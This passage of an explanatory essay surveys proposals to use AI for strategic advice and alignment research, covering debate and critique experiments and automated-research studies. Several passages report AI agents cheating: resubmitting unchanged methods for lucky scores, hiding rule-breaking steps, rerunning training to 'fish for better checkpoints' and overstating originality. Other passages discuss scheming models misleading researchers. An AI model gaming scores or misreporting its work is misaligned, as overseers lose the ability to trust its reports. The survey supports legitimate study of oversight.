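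If improving AI advice required more capable AI, the work could speed up the dangers it was meant to reduce. In response, Finnveden favours "understanding", such as forecasting and policy analysis, over "building", such as programming and biological research. He thinks the two need somewhat different methods. Builders can usually find out quickly whether something works and can divide a problem into specialised parts, while understanding a political crisis means combining messy information from many fields and correcting for political bias.

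He also distinguishes a model's underlying abilities from people's skill in drawing on them. Better questions, searches and checks can improve an existing model's advice without making the model more capable. They would also reveal more of what the model can do, which helps people judge how dangerous it is. Forethought now says that developers could build many useful tools with existing models and that the main obstacle is a lack of investment.

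The forecasting results give this mixed support. *Programming Prescience* found that elaborate reasoning methods, including some borrowed from human forecasters, often failed to improve a bot's results. This suggests that much of the recent progress came from better general models. Good design may still matter, because the ten best bots did much better than the full field, although some of the weaker bots may have used weaker models.

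### AI advisers that recommend slowing down

One hope is that such tools would advise against developing AI too fast. In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai suggests that when AI systems can design their own successors, one with good strategic judgement might realise that nobody yet knows how to make the next generation safe. It could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

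A commenter on Dai's essay said this would require people to seek advice from AI systems, and the systems to be trustworthy. Rival governments and companies would also need a shared way to check the systems' reasoning, so that each could trust what the others' AI advisers said. With these in place, if rapid acceleration were dangerous, the advisers would say so, and everyone could act on the warning together.

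Another commenter objected that many people already have the strategic competence to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world. A company that puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent may still continue if it expects its rivals to do so. Better beliefs would stop the race only if the companies were racing because they disagreed about the danger. Otherwise, the companies would also need an agreement and a way to verify that everyone was keeping it.

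Developers might also train their systems to play down the risks. Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI systems had aims of their own, because being better at strategy would help them take power. He therefore recommends it only to people who are fairly confident that AI systems of roughly human ability will be aligned.

Dai has also questioned whether anyone can build such an adviser safely. AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, and make up for it with enormous amounts of data. This works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts, but history offers few examples of long-term strategy, and the results take years to appear. Dai asks whether AI can become wise in such fields without learning far more efficiently. If it can't, people working on better advice might find a way to make AI learn that efficiently, which would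 make it more capable at everything else too, before anyone was ready for it.

Forethought suggests collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, which could provide some of the missing data. But an AI trained to match those judgements might also learn the mistakes in them, and Dai thinks people are terrible at strategy.

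## Proposals to use AI to strengthen alignment researchers' thinking

Alignment researchers have to make judgements that nobody can check against known answers, and the AI that helps them may closely resemble the AI they are judging. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues an aim of its own. The company can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so its researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much these reveal about the new one. The model may be a better mathematician or programmer than they are, and if it is scheming, it has a reason to mislead them.

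*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and that human judgement gets systematically wrong. Combining evidence is one example. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten papers rely on the same assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The odds are then about 2 to 1 and the risk is about 33 per cent, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

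In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed them. Proposals for using AI in this work range from a researcher steering a model sentence by sentence to AI doing nearly all of the research.

### Cyborgism: steering a model by hand

Cyborgism, a proposal from 2023, leaves the most thinking to the researcher. Its supporters wanted to speed up alignment research without building autonomous AI agents, because better agents would also be more dangerous. They preferred base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to act as helpful assistants. A base model can produce many ideas but doesn't stick to a purpose, so the researcher provides one.

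One tool for this is Loom, which arranges a language model's alternative continuations of a text in a tree. The user can follow one branch, prune others, or go back and try again. Someone who picks from eight continuations 20 times in a row has chosen one of 8²⁰ paths, about a billion billion, so they can steer the text a long way without writing a word. But the result is limited by their sense of which ideas are promising. They also need a feel for how the model behaves, which takes long practice.

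The evidence for cyborgism is mostly personal testimony. Janus, the pseudonymous researcher who built Loom, worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months and said it had not been a massive direct help with alignment research, because the model was too weak. Janus did report understanding language models better. That would be an effect *of* the tool, but nobody measured it. Another user described losing sleep and no longer feeling any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. Critics asked how anyone could tell whether the person was still in control, and supporters worried that people building more powerful AI would use the same tools.

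A person who makes every important choice also limits the speed of the work. If a share *h* of a project has to go at human speed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If a fifth of a project's work is done at human speed and the rest is done 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only 4.8 times as fast. Cyborgism therefore suits researchers who value control more than speed. AI companies have built agents anyway, so the proposal can no longer prevent that, but researchers can still choose cyborgism for their own work.

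### AI critiques and debates

Assisted evaluation is less demanding for the person, who only has to judge an answer and has AI to help. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a similar model to criticise computer code. People working with this critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The AI found most of the bugs, and the people helped by rejecting false alarms.

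In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could follow an argument that the judge could not have produced. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who judged debates about a story they had not read were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the debaters could quote the story, so part of the gain may have come from reading the quotations.

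Two newer experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Participants judged specific claims about the disease before and after talking with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The researchers told the adviser which side to argue, and that side was right about half the time.

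*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant saw a single debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

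| Condition | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | about 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, single adviser | about 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Scientific topics, debate followed by a different claim on the same topic | about 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

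The sample sizes for the scientific topics are the ones that best fit the percentages.

Debate did better than a single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, but this depended on how often the adviser was wrong. From the breakdown that Rahman and colleagues give, people ended up right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, and people react to it in the same way, their accuracy is

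0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

When *q* is about 0.7, this equals the 70 per cent achieved with debate. An adviser that was right nine times in ten would bring people to 79 per cent, well above debate. Debate therefore protects people against a bad adviser, and alignment researchers often won't know how reliable their adviser is.

People were also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after talking to the single adviser. Even the debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50 per cent.

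On the scientific topics, about 53 of 92 people chose the correct one of two statements after the debate, which is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Chance could also explain the difference between this group and the group with a single adviser. The experiment does show that debate can correct false beliefs, since accuracy started well below 50 per cent. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

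The last row of the table gives the closest measure of whether people learned anything they could use elsewhere. Carro and colleagues describe the rise of about eight points as a benefit that transfers, but they report a *p*-value of 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. Neither experiment tested whether judging debates makes people better at judging claims without a debate.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is not a reliable solution either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance.

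In both experiments, lay people judged claims that experts had already settled, but alignment researchers would be judging unsettled ones. A debate is supposed to narrow a large disagreement to a small point that the judge can decide. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in a safety assessment, this point might be how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, and experts may disagree about that too. Existing forms of debate also have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

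### When people and AI together do worse

A person with an AI assistant can still do worse than the AI would have done alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them usually helped when people were better than the AI, but usually hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. The combination did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about one in ten results involved creating something.

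The experiments appeared by mid-2023, so nearly all of them used AI much weaker than today's. With stronger AI, more tasks fall into the category where adding a person made results worse. The Berkeley forecasting results fit this pattern, since people with AI did far worse on average than the AI models alone.

This is a concern for human oversight, which matters most when the AI is more capable than the person. But the experiments measured average accuracy with AI systems designed to help. An overseer who slightly lowers the quality of ordinary work could still be worth having if they prevented one disastrous mistake, and the meta-analysis did not measure that benefit.

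### Handing over the research

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results, and people check their work. This has worked best where a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in smaller models. Five agents at a time worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training a model and getting a score.

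Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a benchmark result from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, would close half the gap. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that improved one benchmark result and left another unchanged would score zero. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

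The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had offered ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

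People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices may be harder to hand over to AI. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating new benchmarks and found that human researchers still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two studies suggest that human direction matters more when someone has to invent a good score than when one already exists.

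Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded the 2.4 per cent (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had concealed a step that broke the rules. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers may have missed some cases.

### What it took to notice the problems

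*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a misleading report could easily have been mistaken for a success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable achieved no real improvement.

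Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their methods as more original than they were.

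To see through this, a reviewer had to know which ideas already existed and suspect that repeated runs had inflated the scores. Sol's method also made training slower. It appeared to achieve 35 per cent of the human method's gain until the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the rules. The models' working notes helped a great deal. Fable had written that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). That remark was not in the finished report, and a future model might not write it down.

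In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents did all the engineering, but researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

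Here the agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drawn conclusions that were too broad, though they had not faked anything. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the data question, objected that an agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few without success. He also recognised that the paper added nothing to two earlier ones. Someone new to the subject might have spotted the faulty logic but would probably have missed the overlap.

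AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults, but they listed the serious ones among minor complaints and mostly recommended a "weak reject", while the experts were much harsher. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. So the experts' main advantage was knowing which faults were fatal. The experts may also have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models.

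Reading the finished paper may not be enough. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran its experiments as described. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study with the two rejected papers, says the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

### Does checking depend on practice?

If alignment researchers mainly check what AI produces, they could gradually get worse at checking it. Checking takes skill, which people gain and keep through practice, and AI takes over the work that used to give them that practice. Researchers would then catch fewer mistakes just as AI systems began to make subtler ones. Each step of this argument is plausible, but some steps have much better evidence than others.

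Checking work sometimes takes less skill than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that they are 89 and 97. Much of the work by Chen's agents was also easy to check, because a computer could score every method. But someone still had to judge whether a benchmark for deception measures the kind that matters, which can't be settled by calculation. On such questions, the checker may need to know nearly as much as the person who did the work.

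There is good evidence from simpler tasks that knowledge helps people notice errors. For example, students who understood mathematics better were more likely to notice that a calculator was rigged. The two rejected papers suggest the same is true of AI research, although the study didn't include less expert human reviewers for comparison.

AI reviewers might supply the missing skill. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers mostly rejected the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show that the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different verdicts. AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the paper. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same training to make correlated mistakes.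 They also expect training that rewards human approval to leave mainly the mistakes that people don't notice.

There is good evidence that people need practice to acquire a skill. The most relevant comes from the software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI and then did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. The evidence that experts lose a skill when AI takes over is weaker, because the Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy had conflicting results. Nobody has followed alignment researchers over time, so applying either result to them is extrapolation. The argument is therefore stronger for a student who starts out with AI agents than for someone who did ten years of research before agents existed.

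Whether AI reduces how much practice people get depends on how they use it. Cyborgism keeps the researcher making choices throughout the work. A researcher who only approves finished papers gets little practice at designing experiments, but could get more practice at reviewing than anyone has had before. The reviewing practice will help only if they find out when their judgments were wrong, and in alignment research they often won't.

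Researchers could create that feedback artificially. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to try to find them. They also suggest using research whose results are known but too recent for the AI to have learned. They propose these exercises as ways to study oversight, but the exercises could also train the people who do it, just as planted images of weapons train airport screeners. However, people can only practise on the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some AI errors to look unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

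Researchers who regularly worked without AI would lose little output. Suppose AI makes a researcher three times as productive, and they work without it one day in ten. Their average output is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8 times their output without AI, instead of 3. However much faster AI makes them, working without it one day in ten reduces their output by less than a tenth. A company in a close race might still drop those days, because it would see the gain in output immediately but not the loss of skill.

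Some people may think time is too short for any of this to matter. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that making superintelligence safe could take a great deal of work, done quickly, because AI may soon speed up its own development. If the decisive work happens in the next few years, most of the checking will be done by people who trained before AI could do the work for them. A slow decline in the training of new researchers would then come too late to make much difference.

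This is a reasonable reply to worries about the next generation, but today's experts have expertise in current research. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to move towards concepts and arguments that people don't know, and experienced researchers would be beginners there. There are also few such experts. Spending just one hour on each of the 1,601 records from Chen's agents would take one person most of a working year, and the faster AI research goes, the less time there will be for each record.
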